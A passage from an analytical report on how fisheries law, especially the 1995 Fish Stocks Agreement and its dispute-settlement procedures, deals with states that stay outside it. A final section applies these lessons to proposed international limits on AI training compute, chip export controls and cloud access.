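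The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Welch and colleagues counted gaps in the records of boats that normally broadcast, while the radar study also detected boats that never do. The radar images covered mainly coastal waters, where many vessels are not required to carry a public transponder. They therefore don't show that three quarters of high-seas tuna boats are missing from public tracking, or that a boat missing from it is operating illegally.

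Even the size of China's distant-water fleet is uncertain. Scott and Liu cite estimates ranging from 3,000 to 17,000 vessels, while the Chinese government counted 2,551 in 2022. Measuring the share of a fleet that breaks the rules requires first settling on the fleet's size.

### The governments' own reviews

The Agreement's latest review conference met in May 2023. At the preparatory meeting in March, the UN's legal counsel, Miguel de Serpa Soares, said the FAO's overview showed no improvement in the overall status of most stocks since the previous review in 2016. Delegates also heard that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing remained pervasive, which "could be one reason" for the lack of improvement.

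That wording is suitably careful, since a stock may stay depleted because outsiders fish it, because members set the quota too high, or because the water has warmed. Several delegations complained that the review material dwelt on overfished stocks and neglected successes, and one pointed to jack mackerel in the South Pacific, which had recovered under the regional organization there. Others regretted that so few governments had answered the UN's questionnaire. With so few replies, a review that depends on governments reporting on themselves can't provide much evidence about states that stay outside on purpose.

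The parties met in New York in May 2026 for their nineteenth round of consultations, scheduled for 20–22 May in the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting* (2026). They discussed what the new treaty on high-seas biodiversity means for fisheries and the organizations that manage them, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU Statement for the 19th session* (2026). The consultations were not designed to measure whether outsiders were fishing less. The treaty, which entered into force in January, may eventually close parts of the high seas to fishing. Scott and Liu doubt that it will change much for distant-water fleets, because the main fishing states worked during the negotiations to limit its effect on them.

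#### The Mombasa declaration

A different group of fifteen governments responded to the lack of data by adopting the Mombasa declaration at the Our Ocean Conference in Kenya on 17 June 2026. Gabon became the sixteenth signatory. The signatories promise to modernize their vessel registers, improve monitoring and share data with the FAO, as The Standard's *Global data declaration targets illegal fishing* (2026) reports. They also support a charter that calls for governments to publish fishing licences and collect information on who ultimately owns each vessel.

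The signatories include Panama and Liberia, which run two of the world's largest open ship registries, and Cameroon, which had a red card at the end of 2024. Peru also signed, although it has accepted neither the Agreement nor the Law of the Sea Convention. South Korea is the only major distant-water fishing nation on the list. France signed on behalf of its overseas territories, according to World Fishing.

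China, India, Indonesia, Russia, the United States and Vietnam did not sign the Mombasa Declaration, according to a press report cited in Shinn's *Major Fishing Powers Fail to Sign Mombasa Declaration* (2026). ADF's *China Refuses to Sign Agreement to Combat Illegal Fishing* (2026), in a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, describes China as refusing to sign, but it cites no statement of refusal and does not mention that the United States had not signed either. More than 30 countries attended, so about half did not sign. Kenya, the host, is not on the list.

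All six absentees except China are parties to the Agreement. Joining it is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will publish the records that would show it is meeting its duties under the Agreement. The declaration isn't a treaty, and signing it doesn't oblige a government to keep its boats out of anyone's fishery.

### Separating the law from the pressure

No published study appears to have separated the effect of the Agreement's legal duty from the effect of closed ports and markets. A researcher would need to compare states that faced the same commercial pressure but differed in whether Article 17(2) bound them, and such states are hard to find. Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines all accepted the duty within about two years of an EU warning, so any change in their fleets could be due to the duty or the warning.

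The timing of events doesn't settle whether the Agreement reduced fishing by outsiders. South Africa withdrew its trawlers from the South Tasman Rise before the Agreement was in force for any state. The toothfish estimates show no sign of an effect from the Agreement's entry into force, as they should if it had been decisive.

The statistical study *Flags for Sale* comes closest to a direct test. Its finding that owners prefer uncooperative flags, whether or not the flag state has ratified the agreement, suggests that ratification alone changes little about how a registry behaves. But the study covers what attracts owners to a flag, so it doesn't measure how much their boats caught in managed waters or what those boats would have done if no state had ratified.

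On this evidence, pressure on ports, markets and individual ships has a better record than the legal duty alone. Panama's accession, the toothfish decline and the speed of the Southeast Asian ratifications all support this, though each may have other causes. The duty may still matter, because a red card has to rest on a breach of international law, and a clearer obligation makes one easier to justify. If the law works mainly by giving importers a reason to act, a comparison that treats law and pressure as alternatives will understate the law's effect.

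A better test would look at the licences that Article 17(2) forbids outsiders to issue. If governments published every high-seas licence, a researcher could count the parties and non-parties that issue forbidden ones, and compare countries that depend equally on the European market. The Mombasa signatories have endorsed publishing licences. They include Panama and Peru, which would make a useful comparison because only Panama is bound by the Agreement. The largest fleets belong mostly to states that didn't sign, so for now the test would leave out most of the boats.

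## When an outsider can be taken to court

If Belize licenses a boat to fish a stock it has promised to leave alone, another party to the Agreement can start a case against it, and Belize cannot block the case by refusing to take part. Part VIII of the Agreement (Articles 27 to 32) sets out the procedure. But the public record contains no judgment or award under Part VIII between December 2001, when the Agreement entered into force, and December 2026. The main court cases about high-seas fishing relied on other rules, and none was against an outsider.

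### From expert panels to arbitration

Part VIII opens with Article 27, which obliges states to settle their disputes by peaceful means of their own choice. Article 28 requires them to prevent disputes by giving fisheries organizations efficient ways of making decisions. Under Article 29, if both states agree, they can refer a technical disagreement to a panel of experts, which tries to resolve it quickly without a binding procedure. Such a panel could have helped when Australia and New Zealand disagreed about whether the orange roughy on the South Tasman Rise were a single straddling stock.

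The compulsory part is in Article 30. The drafters did not create a new court. As the text published in the Centre for International Law's *1995 Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions of the United Nations* (1995) shows, they borrowed Part XV of the Law of the Sea Convention. It applies to disputes between parties about the Agreement itself, and to disputes about a regional fisheries treaty to which both states belong. Neither state has to be a party to the Convention. A case runs roughly as follows:

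1. The two states exchange views and try to settle. If they have already agreed on another procedure that ends in a binding decision, they use that one.
2. If they cannot settle, either of them can start a case alone. The possible forums are the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, the International Court of Justice, an arbitral tribunal under Annex VII of the Convention, and a special tribunal of experts under Annex VIII.
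3. States may declare in advance which forum they prefer. If the two states have chosen the same one, the case goes there. Otherwise it goes to Annex VII arbitration, which is also the default for a state that has made no choice.
4. An Annex VII tribunal normally has five members. Each side appoints one, and they agree on the other three. If the respondent appoints nobody, the president of ITLOS does it instead.
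5. If the respondent stays away, the tribunal can still decide the case, once it is satisfied that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. Its award is final and binding.

Arbitration is therefore the norm, as Rayfuse (2005) points out in *The Future of Compulsory Dispute Settlement Under the Law of the Sea*. Canada chose arbitration under Annex VII in a 1999 declaration that i-law reproduces, while the United States chose a special tribunal under Annex VIII. Because their choices differ, the case would go to Annex VII arbitration if one sued the other over Pacific tuna.

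Under Article 30(5), the judges apply the Convention, the Agreement, any relevant regional treaty and generally accepted conservation standards, "with a view to ensuring the conservation" of the stocks. In a case against Belize, they could therefore consult the western Pacific commission's treaty, even though Belize never joined it. The reference to conservation arguably also gives them a reason to favour protecting the stocks when the science is uncertain.

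### Protecting the stock while the case runs

A court can issue urgent orders, known as provisional measures, because the fish may be gone before a final award. Article 290 of the Convention allows these measures to protect the parties' rights or prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Article 31(2) of the Agreement also allows them to prevent damage to the stock itself, even if that damage isn't serious.

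While an arbitral tribunal is being set up, ITLOS can issue the order if the two states do not agree on another court within two weeks. It must find that the tribunal would, on first impression, have jurisdiction, and that the matter is too urgent to wait for the tribunal. A party to the Agreement that has not joined the Convention may opt out of this power by declaration.

Article 7 provides another route to an urgent order. Coastal states and the states fishing the adjacent high seas must make their limits compatible. If they cannot agree even on temporary arrangements, any of them may ask a court for provisional measures. Serdy (2005), in *The Paradoxical Success of UNCLOS Part XV*, reads this as a procedure in its own right. He concedes that judges are not the best people to set catch limits, but thinks the prospect of their doing so gives states a strong reason to compromise.

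### What coastal states keep out of court

Article 32 carries over the Convention's main exception for fisheries. Under Article 297(3) of the Convention, a coastal state need not accept a case about its sovereign rights over fish in its exclusive economic zone, including how it sets its catch limit and shares out any surplus. As Guðmundsdóttir (2021) explains, coastal states were not ready to let international judges rule on fisheries in zones they had only just gained. In extreme cases, such as a manifest failure to protect a stock, another state can force the coastal state into conciliation, but the conciliators' report isn't binding.

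The exception favours coastal states. Suppose a tuna stock moves between Fiji's waters and the high seas. Fiji can sue Belize over what Belizean boats catch on the high seas, but Belize cannot sue Fiji over the catch limit Fiji sets in its own waters. Belize might argue that Fiji had breached its duty to keep that limit compatible with the one for the high seas. Fiji would reply that this was still a challenge to its own limit, and no tribunal has decided which argument is right.

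States can fill this gap with a different treaty. The EU took the United Kingdom to arbitration under their post-Brexit trade agreement over a ban on sandeel fishing in British waters. The arbitrators ruled partly in the EU's favour in April 2025, about six months after the EU asked for a tribunal. Article 32 of the Fish Stocks Agreement would have let the United Kingdom refuse such a case under that Agreement.

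### Four possible respondents

Suppose New Zealand, which is a party to the Convention as well as the Agreement, wants to sue over the longliner near Fiji. What it can argue depends on the boat's flag state:

| Flag state | Position of the flag state | Treaty New Zealand could use | What it could argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Member and party to the Agreement | The Agreement and the commission's treaty | Korea broke the commission's measures or failed to control the boat |
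| Belize | Non-member, but party to the Agreement | The Agreement | Belize licensed the boat in breach of Article 17(2) or failed to control it |
| Mexico | Non-member and non-party, but bound by the Convention | The Convention | Mexico failed to cooperate or to conserve the stock |
| Peru | In neither treaty, and a non-member | Neither | Nothing, unless Peru has consented in some other way |

#### A member

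Joining a fisheries commission can expose a state to a lawsuit even if it has never accepted the Agreement. As Serdy notes, the newer fisheries treaties, including those for the western Pacific and the southeast Atlantic, apply the Agreement's dispute procedures to all their members. China belongs to the western Pacific commission, so New Zealand could take it to arbitration over the commission's rules. Taiwan cannot use courts open only to states, and the commission's treaty requires disputes with it to go to arbitration under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's rules.

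An older regional treaty may have no such clause. Article 30(2) fills the gap, but only between members that have both joined the Agreement.

#### A non-member that is a party

Part VIII seems best designed for the case against Belize. New Zealand would have to show that the commission's measures covered the tuna, that Belize had neither joined nor agreed to apply them, and that Belize had licensed the boat anyway. New Zealand would not need to prove any rule of customary law.

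Belize could argue in its defence that the measures discriminated against it, or that the members had refused to let it join although it had a real interest in the fishery. It could also sue first, because Article 8(3) gives it a right to join that a tribunal can enforce. But it would have to sue the members, since the commission is not a party to the Agreement. In an organization that decides by consensus, a ruling against one or two members would not by itself get Belize a quota.

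#### A non-party bound by the Convention

New Zealand can take Mexico to a tribunal without Mexico's further consent, but only for disputes about the Convention. The tribunal could not rule that Mexico had breached Article 17(2) of the Agreement.

New Zealand would therefore rely on Articles 64 and 116 to 119. Its case would be strong if Mexico had put no limit on its fleet and ignored every invitation to talk. In July 2016, arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China found that China had breached the Convention by failing to stop its vessels from fishing at two reefs in the Philippines' zone. They drew on the 2015 advisory opinion on flag states' duties. Their ruling concerned national waters, so New Zealand would still have to persuade a tribunal that a similar duty existed on the high seas and that Mexico had breached it. Even then, the tribunal would most likely order Mexico to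 negotiate seriously and control its fleet, not to leave the fishery.

The United States, in the opposite position to Mexico, has joined the Agreement but not the Convention (Young, 2017, *The 'Law of the Sea' Obligations Underpinning Fisheries Subsidies Disciplines*). It has still accepted much of the Convention's court system for fishing disputes, because Article 30 covers parties to the Agreement "whether or not they are also Parties to the Convention". Japan could therefore sue the United States over high-seas tuna, and the United States could sue Japan. Neither could use Part VIII of the Agreement for a dispute about something other than fishing, such as seabed mining.

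#### A state in neither treaty

Neither treaty lets New Zealand compel Peru to appear in court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in advance. Peru did so in 2003, subject to conditions. A claimant whose own declaration met those conditions would still have to show that Peru had broken customary law, and that is the weakest argument against an outsider. Venezuela is also outside both treaties and has made no such declaration, so it can decline the court's jurisdiction.

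### The arrest of the *Estai*

These declarations can contain broad exceptions, as Spain discovered. In May 1994 Canada changed its law so that it could act against foreign vessels on the high seas off Newfoundland. The new provisions, reproduced in the United Nations' *Coastal Fisheries Protection Act Amendment of 12 May 1994* (1994), made it an offence for certain classes of foreign vessel to fish for straddling stocks there in breach of measures that Canada prescribed. Canadian officers could board such a vessel, and could use force likely to disable it if they needed to arrest the master.

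Canada's first regulations covered stateless vessels and those from six registries, including Panama and Belize, so the original targets were mostly outsiders. In March 1995 Canada added Spanish and Portuguese vessels. The EU belonged to the regional organization but had objected to its share of the Greenland halibut, as the rules allowed.

On 9 March a Canadian patrol boat seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the Canadian coast, according to InforMEA's *Fisheries Jurisdiction case (Spain v. Canada)* (1998). Spain sued on 28 March, arguing that only Spain had jurisdiction over a Spanish ship on the high seas. But on the day the Canadian government introduced its bill, it had also changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over conservation measures against vessels in that area.

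The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998) summarizes why the Court decided, by twelve votes to five, that it could not hear the case. Spain said the dispute was about sovereignty, but the judges found it was about Canada's pursuit, arrest and detention of the ship, which fell within the reservation. Whether Canada had acted lawfully was a question for the merits and had no bearing on what the reservation meant. The Court therefore never ruled on whether a coastal state may arrest a foreign trawler to save a straddling stock.

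Canada would find it harder to keep a similar case out of court today, because it and Spain are both parties to the Agreement, which allows no reservations. Canada does refuse compulsory procedures for certain disputes that the Convention lets states exclude, including some about law enforcement. It could argue that the law enforcement exclusion applies because the arrest protected fish belonging partly to its own zone. Spain would answer that this exclusion covers only enforcement of a coastal state's rights within its zone, and that the *Estai* was well outside Canada's. Spain seems to have the better argument.

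Outsiders would have less protection. In a debate reproduced by openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP said officials planned to keep applying the 1994 law to vessels from non-signatories and flags of convenience after Canada ratified the Agreement. If Canada arrested a Mexican trawler under that law, Mexico could not use Part VIII, but it could still sue under the Convention, which Canada joined in 2003.

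### Southern bluefin tuna

The southern bluefin tuna dispute shows that a court can do a lot before it decides a case, and that the result can easily be undone. Japan, Australia and New Zealand managed the stock under a 1993 treaty. When they could not agree on a new catch limit, Japan began an "experimental" fishing programme in 1998 to test whether the stock was recovering. Under the programme, Japan caught 1,464 tonnes that year and 2,198 tonnes in 1999, on top of its ordinary quota.

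Australia and New Zealand started arbitration under the Convention on 15 July 1999 and asked ITLOS for urgent measures on 30 July. Japan replied that the dispute was scientific rather than legal and arose under the 1993 treaty, not the Convention. It wanted six more months of negotiation, with independent scientists resolving whatever remained. The judges found that the dispute also concerned points of law and that the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction. The judges could not settle the scientific argument, but they thought caution was needed because all three states agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever.

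The order of 27 August, printed in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), gave Australia and New Zealand most of what they had asked for:

- By 18 votes to 4, the judges told the three states to keep to their last agreed quotas, which were 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. The 1999 experimental catch would count against Japan's.
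- By 20 votes to 2, they barred further experimental fishing unless the other two states agreed or the catch came out of the quota.
- By 21 votes to 1, they told the three states to resume negotiations without delay.

Japan had already promised to end the 1999 programme by 31 August, four days after the order. The order therefore did little to reduce the programme's catch that year, but it made Japan start deducting that catch from its later quotas.

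On 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, and they revoked the order. They accepted that the dispute arose under both the Convention and the 1993 treaty. But Article 281 of the Convention lets states agree to exclude its compulsory procedures. The majority thought the 1993 treaty had excluded them by allowing a case to go to court only with both sides' consent, although the treaty did not say so explicitly.

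If that reasoning were sound, it could also weaken Part VIII, which incorporates Article 281 along with the rest of Part XV. A member could point to the consent clause in an old regional treaty and refuse to appear. That risk has looked smaller since 2015, when the arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China disagreed with the 2000 award and held that states must exclude the procedures clearly. A non-member such as Belize would have even less to rely on, because it isn't a party to the old treaty.

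By the time of the award, Japan had given back 711 tonnes. A 2001 settlement let it catch 356 of these again, leaving a net 355 tonnes given back out of 3,662, or just under 10%. Serdy thinks Australia and New Zealand treated a ruling on jurisdiction as though they had lost on the merits, partly because senior officials had come to find the dispute embarrassing.

He nevertheless counts the litigation as useful. During the case, Japan accepted a 1,500-tonne limit on its experimental catch so it could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Its officials also learned that joining a regional organization had not released Japan from the Convention. The net repayment therefore understates what the case achieved, though nobody can say how much Japan would have caught without the case.

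### Swordfish and herring

Two later disputes reached international judges and ended without a ruling. In both, the parties fought over closed ports as well as fish.

Chile had closed its ports to Spanish vessels that caught swordfish just outside its waters. In 2000 the EU challenged the closure at the World Trade Organization (WTO), while Chile wanted judges to decide whether the EU had met its duty to conserve the stock. In December the two sides agreed to put the conservation dispute to a five-judge chamber of ITLOS. Within months they suspended both cases to negotiate. They repeatedly extended the suspension, and the chamber closed the case at their request in December 2009. Chile did not join the Agreement until 2016, so neither side could use Part VIII in this dispute.

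Atlanto-Scandian herring migrates between several countries' waters and the high seas. In 2013 the Faroe Islands left the arrangement for sharing the stock and set their own quota at about 17% of the recommended catch, up from about 5%. The EU prepared to close its ports and market to Faroese herring and mackerel, and did so that August. Denmark, acting for the Faroe Islands, started Annex VII arbitration against the EU the same month and complained to the WTO in November.

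Denmark and the EU had both joined the Agreement, but the claim relied on the Convention's article on stocks shared between coastal states. The two sides reached an understanding in June 2014, the EU lifted its measures in August, and the arbitrators ended the case in September. The Faroe Islands kept a larger share of the herring than before the dispute. The arbitration may have helped, but so may the WTO complaint and the EU's interest in a settlement.

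### How long a case takes

| Case | Time from first filing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna, urgent order | 43 days | Catch limits and negotiations |
| Southern bluefin tuna, arbitration | Nearly 13 months | No jurisdiction |
| Atlanto-Scandian herring | 13 months | Settled without a ruling |
| *Estai* | 3 years and 8 months | No jurisdiction |
| Swordfish | 9 years | Settled without a ruling |

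Of these results, only the urgent order came within a fishing season, and even that may be too slow for a stock that gathers in one place. In 43 days, the two South African trawlers on the South Tasman Rise could have caught 12,900 tonnes of orange roughy, more than five times the year's limit, if the fish had lasted that long. A tribunal could do more for a long-lived tuna that many boats catch slowly across an ocean, because a state can make up for an excess catch by catching less in later years.

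The quickest procedure in Part XV helps shipowners. If a coastal state arrests a foreign vessel for fishing in its zone, the flag state can ask ITLOS to order the vessel's release on a reasonable bond. Russia used this procedure for the *Volga*, a longliner that Australia had caught with toothfish near its sub-Antarctic islands, and got a judgment in three weeks. Australia had demanded 3.3 million Australian dollars, including 1 million to guarantee the ship's future good behaviour. ITLOS cut the bond to the value of the ship, about 1.9 million, and ruled that a bond could only be financial. The owners did not pay the reduced bond, and the *Volga* was still in Fremantle three years after its capture.

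Some fisheries organizations have faster procedures, but only members can use them. In the western Pacific, a member that voted against a decision has 30 days to ask for a review, which suspends the decision. In the South Pacific, Russia objected in April 2013 to a jack mackerel limit that gave it no share, and a review panel reported in July. An outsider with the same complaint would have to start an arbitration.

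### Whether the threat of a case works

In 2005, Serdy counted 13 cases under Part XV in almost as many years and took the low number as a sign of success. He argued that a compulsory procedure makes governments comply because somebody could call them to account, even if nobody brings a case, and compared this to military deterrence. He contrasted it with the WTO, where 324 disputes in ten years suggested to him that members often broke the rules. He conceded that nobody can prove there would have been more disputes at sea without Part XV.

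He was replying to Rayfuse, who thought the procedures would play a rather limited part in developing the law. At that time, tribunals had decided only one dispute on its merits. Chang's *Achieving Sustainable Marine Fisheries* similarly found that most cases decided under the Convention had concerned fishing, but that the judges had rarely ruled on the merits.

Governments also have good reasons to avoid suing, whether or not others are complying. Serdy, a former government lawyer, gives two. A government that sues hands its policy to people it cannot control, and it admits that its diplomacy has failed. It also pays for the lawyers while every member benefits from the recovered stock, so each member would rather another sued. Many potential claimants also have their own fleets on the high seas and may not want a broad ruling on what flag states owe.

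States do take the threat of being sued seriously in some settings. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic whaling by twelve votes to four, and the next year Japan excluded disputes about the sea's living resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Canada had made a similar exclusion before it seized the *Estai*. Neither country can exclude high-seas fishing from Part VIII in this way, which makes it more surprising that no state has used Part VIII.

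The three-state fishery shows roughly how credible the threat has to be. A member that leaves gains 100 a year, while the other two lose 200 between them. If a tribunal made it pay for the whole loss, leaving would be unprofitable once the chance of having to pay exceeded 50%. A fourth state that enters from outside gains 400, while the three members lose 500, so the chance would have to exceed 80%. These figures assume that the tribunal can measure the loss and that the loser pays. After 25 years without an award, an owner or a flag state would reasonably put the chance far below either threshold.

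The threat of a lawsuit therefore probably works better among members than against outsiders. Japan met Australia and New Zealand every year in the same commission, and it changed its conduct once they sued. Belize, Guinea, and Trinidad and Tobago had all been open to suit under Part VIII for years when the EU found that they were failing to control their fleets. The EU, a party to the Agreement, could have tried to take any of them to arbitration over boats on the high seas, but it banned their fish instead, which it could do without waiting for a tribunal.

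## Holding states outside an AI training agreement to its thresholds

No international agreement in force limits how large an AI model a country may train. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have got no further than talks. In September 2026 they agreed to start a "super intelligence" dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is just the term Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. That agreement would not limit training, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of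 military AI*).

The rules for states outside an AI training agreement are still only proposals. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips to gradually fit the model to its data. They count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A training threshold is an agreed amount of computing, or level of capability, above which states prohibit training or require permission for it. If the leading states kept to a threshold, a state outside the agreement could catch up with them, much as a free rider gains when other states limit their fishing.

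### What the proposals would do about outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out an early plan that did not bind outsiders. It proposed an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to license large training runs (above a suggested 10²⁴ FLOP), the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Under their own trade laws, certified countries would refuse imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

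Trager and colleagues also suggested making these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an outsider would risk becoming an outsider itself. This addresses a free-rider problem that fishing ports have never solved. They concede that the arrangement might collapse if a few key markets left.

The most detailed recent proposal is much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a complete draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI far smarter than people to threaten human survival. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the higher figure. These articles matter most for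 a state that stays outside:

- Article I: only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Parties must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent such development in other states.
- Article II: if AI development exceeds the treaty's limits without permission from its technical body, parties assume that the aim is superintelligence.
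- Article VI: parties normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. They need authorization to sell them other advanced chips too.
- Article X: parties may help one another to detect dangerous AI work in non-party states, but they don't have to.
- Article XI: a party that has a concern about another party can demand an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. It has no such right against a non-party.
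- Article XII: a party with credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by computer and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means such as sanctions.
- Article XV: a party may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips. Article XII continues to apply to it afterwards.

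Other proposals rely on a similar bargain over chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive to take part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a treaty body that could inspect sites in signatory states, and cites Belfield's idea of a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

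In the two detailed plans, Scher and colleagues take their precedents mainly from arms control, while Trager and colleagues use civil aviation, merchant shipping and the campaign against money laundering. Neither plan is modeled on a fisheries organization, but fisheries law still seems worth examining because the 1995 Agreement has a rule specifically for states that stay out.

### A duty to join or stay out

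An AI version of Article 17(2) would forbid a state from allowing training above the threshold unless the state had joined the agreement or accepted its limits. A state that never consented could invoke the rule that treaties don't bind third parties without their consent, as Mexico can against the Fish Stocks Agreement's rules on tuna.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has this problem. Article XII applies to a non-party that acts "in violation of" the limits on training and chips, but the articles that set those limits impose them on "Each Party", so a non-party cannot violate them. The parties can decide what triggers their own response, but they can't make a non-party's training unlawful by calling it a violation.

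In fisheries, a state outside the Fish Stocks Agreement may still be bound by the Law of the Sea Convention's duty to cooperate. Mexico had accepted that duty, and lawyers can argue about how much it requires. No treaty with nearly universal membership contains a duty to cooperate over AI training, so almost every state outside an AI agreement would be in Peru's position, having accepted no such duty.

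The best substitute is probably the customary duty to prevent harm across borders. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills beside the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all its available means to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The Court added that general international law may require an environmental assessment beforehand. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a government should assess a very large training run, warn other states about it and make sure nobody steals the model.

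This duty suits AI in one respect, because it already covers what a state allows on its own territory. But the Court was describing environmental damage, and a duty of care sets no numerical limit on training. A state outside the agreement could train a model at ten times the threshold and still argue that it had met its duty by testing the model carefully and guarding it well. The harm is also much harder to prove in advance than pollution from a mill. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, while others disagree widely, and a tribunal would struggle to rule against a particular training run on that basis.

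A customary rule against large training runs could emerge later, though the evidence would be hard to collect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often regulate AI in those fields through unpublished documents. Many of the laws it covers exempt them. If a defence ministry privately decided against a large training run because it thought the law forbade one, nobody outside the ministry could count that as state practice.

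Consent is more reliable, and it does not require full membership. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join such a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it has done with nuclear safeguards. The 1995 Agreement made a similar arrangement for fishing entities, but Taiwan would have far more bargaining power over chips because an agreement could hardly work without its factories, while the fisheries organizations could manage without its boats.

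The draft has no comparable status for ordinary states, which looks like an omission. A government that objected to joining a body run by the United States and China might still accept the threshold one year at a time, as El Salvador accepts the tuna commission's rules.

### Inspection on another state's land

Inspectors can board a Korean longliner on the high seas because no state owns those waters and Korea agreed to inspections in advance. But a data centre stands on a state's own territory, where foreign officials may not enter without permission. Waldock's theory of objective regimes helps little here for the same reason, because it requires the consent of the state with authority over that territory, which is the outsider itself.

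Under the draft treaty, once the council in charge, initially the United States and China, calls for a challenge inspection, a party must admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours. The council can ask a non-party for information but has no right to enter its sites. Other states would have to monitor the non-party from outside, using satellite images, records of electricity use, intercepted communications and informants.

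That works better for large sites than small ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half their top speed. More chips shorten the time in proportion, if linking them together costs no speed:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the chips are to find, in Scher and colleagues' judgement |
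|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

The sites that are easiest to find also cross the threshold fastest. A training run on 10,000 chips would cross it in less than the 36 hours a party is allowed just to acknowledge a complaint. A patrol may find a longliner halfway through a trip of several weeks, but states need to know where AI chips are before a training run starts. The draft therefore tries to keep outsiders from having large numbers of chips at all.

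Unlike a boat, a chip could be made with a lock that stops it from working unless the supplying states renew its permission, wherever the buyer takes it. Scher and colleagues discuss such locks and remote shutdown, but cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. A government planning to exceed the threshold would also have good reason to look for chips without these controls.

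### Chips and cloud computing in place of ports

Refusing to sell chips is the closest equivalent to closing a port. A state may stop its companies from exporting chips whether or not the buyer has agreed to any threshold. The timing is also better, because a chip supplier can act before the training begins, whereas a port state acts after the boat has caught the fish.

The strongest reason to think outsiders can be controlled is that AI chips have few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC has around 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A handful of governments could therefore cut off most of the supply of AI chips, whereas states trying to keep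 out illegally caught fish have to watch hundreds of ports.

Those governments would still face a version of the ports' free-rider problem, because a supplier that broke the embargo could charge the outsider a very high price. China also has a growing chip industry, so an agreement that left China out would leave the outsider another place to buy chips. And an embargo would not affect chips the outsider already has, which typically remain useful for a few years.

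Cloud computing is another gap, because a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Under the draft treaty, non-parties could keep renting chips in party states, where the technical body would watch for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues add that parties could ban these rentals if necessary.

The United States has tightened its own rules on advanced chips for national security reasons, without a treaty. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau said it was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US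 arms embargo, a group that includes China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Citing the risk of diversion, the bureau also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

The remote-access part of the rule depends on who the customer is rather than where the data centre is located. Fisheries officials did something similar when they began to pursue a vessel's operator instead of relying on its flag. Both approaches can be evaded by using a shell company to conceal the real parent.

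China is the obvious test of how much such limits slow a country down, since the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused its AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

That is a short lead after years of restrictions. But the restrictions could be avoided by using data centres in third countries, and the rule meant to prevent this is too recent to have shown much effect. China is also unusually hard to hold back because it has its own chip makers and many skilled researchers. Most states that might stay outside an agreement have neither, so an embargo should hold them back more.

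Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to hold outside states to the thresholds. An outside state can start from one without having trained anything, and Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using those already released. The draft treaty sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models, but 100 H100s could reach that in 12 days. A project of that size is unlikely to be stopped by chip controls or detected by satellite.

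### Closing markets and listing offenders

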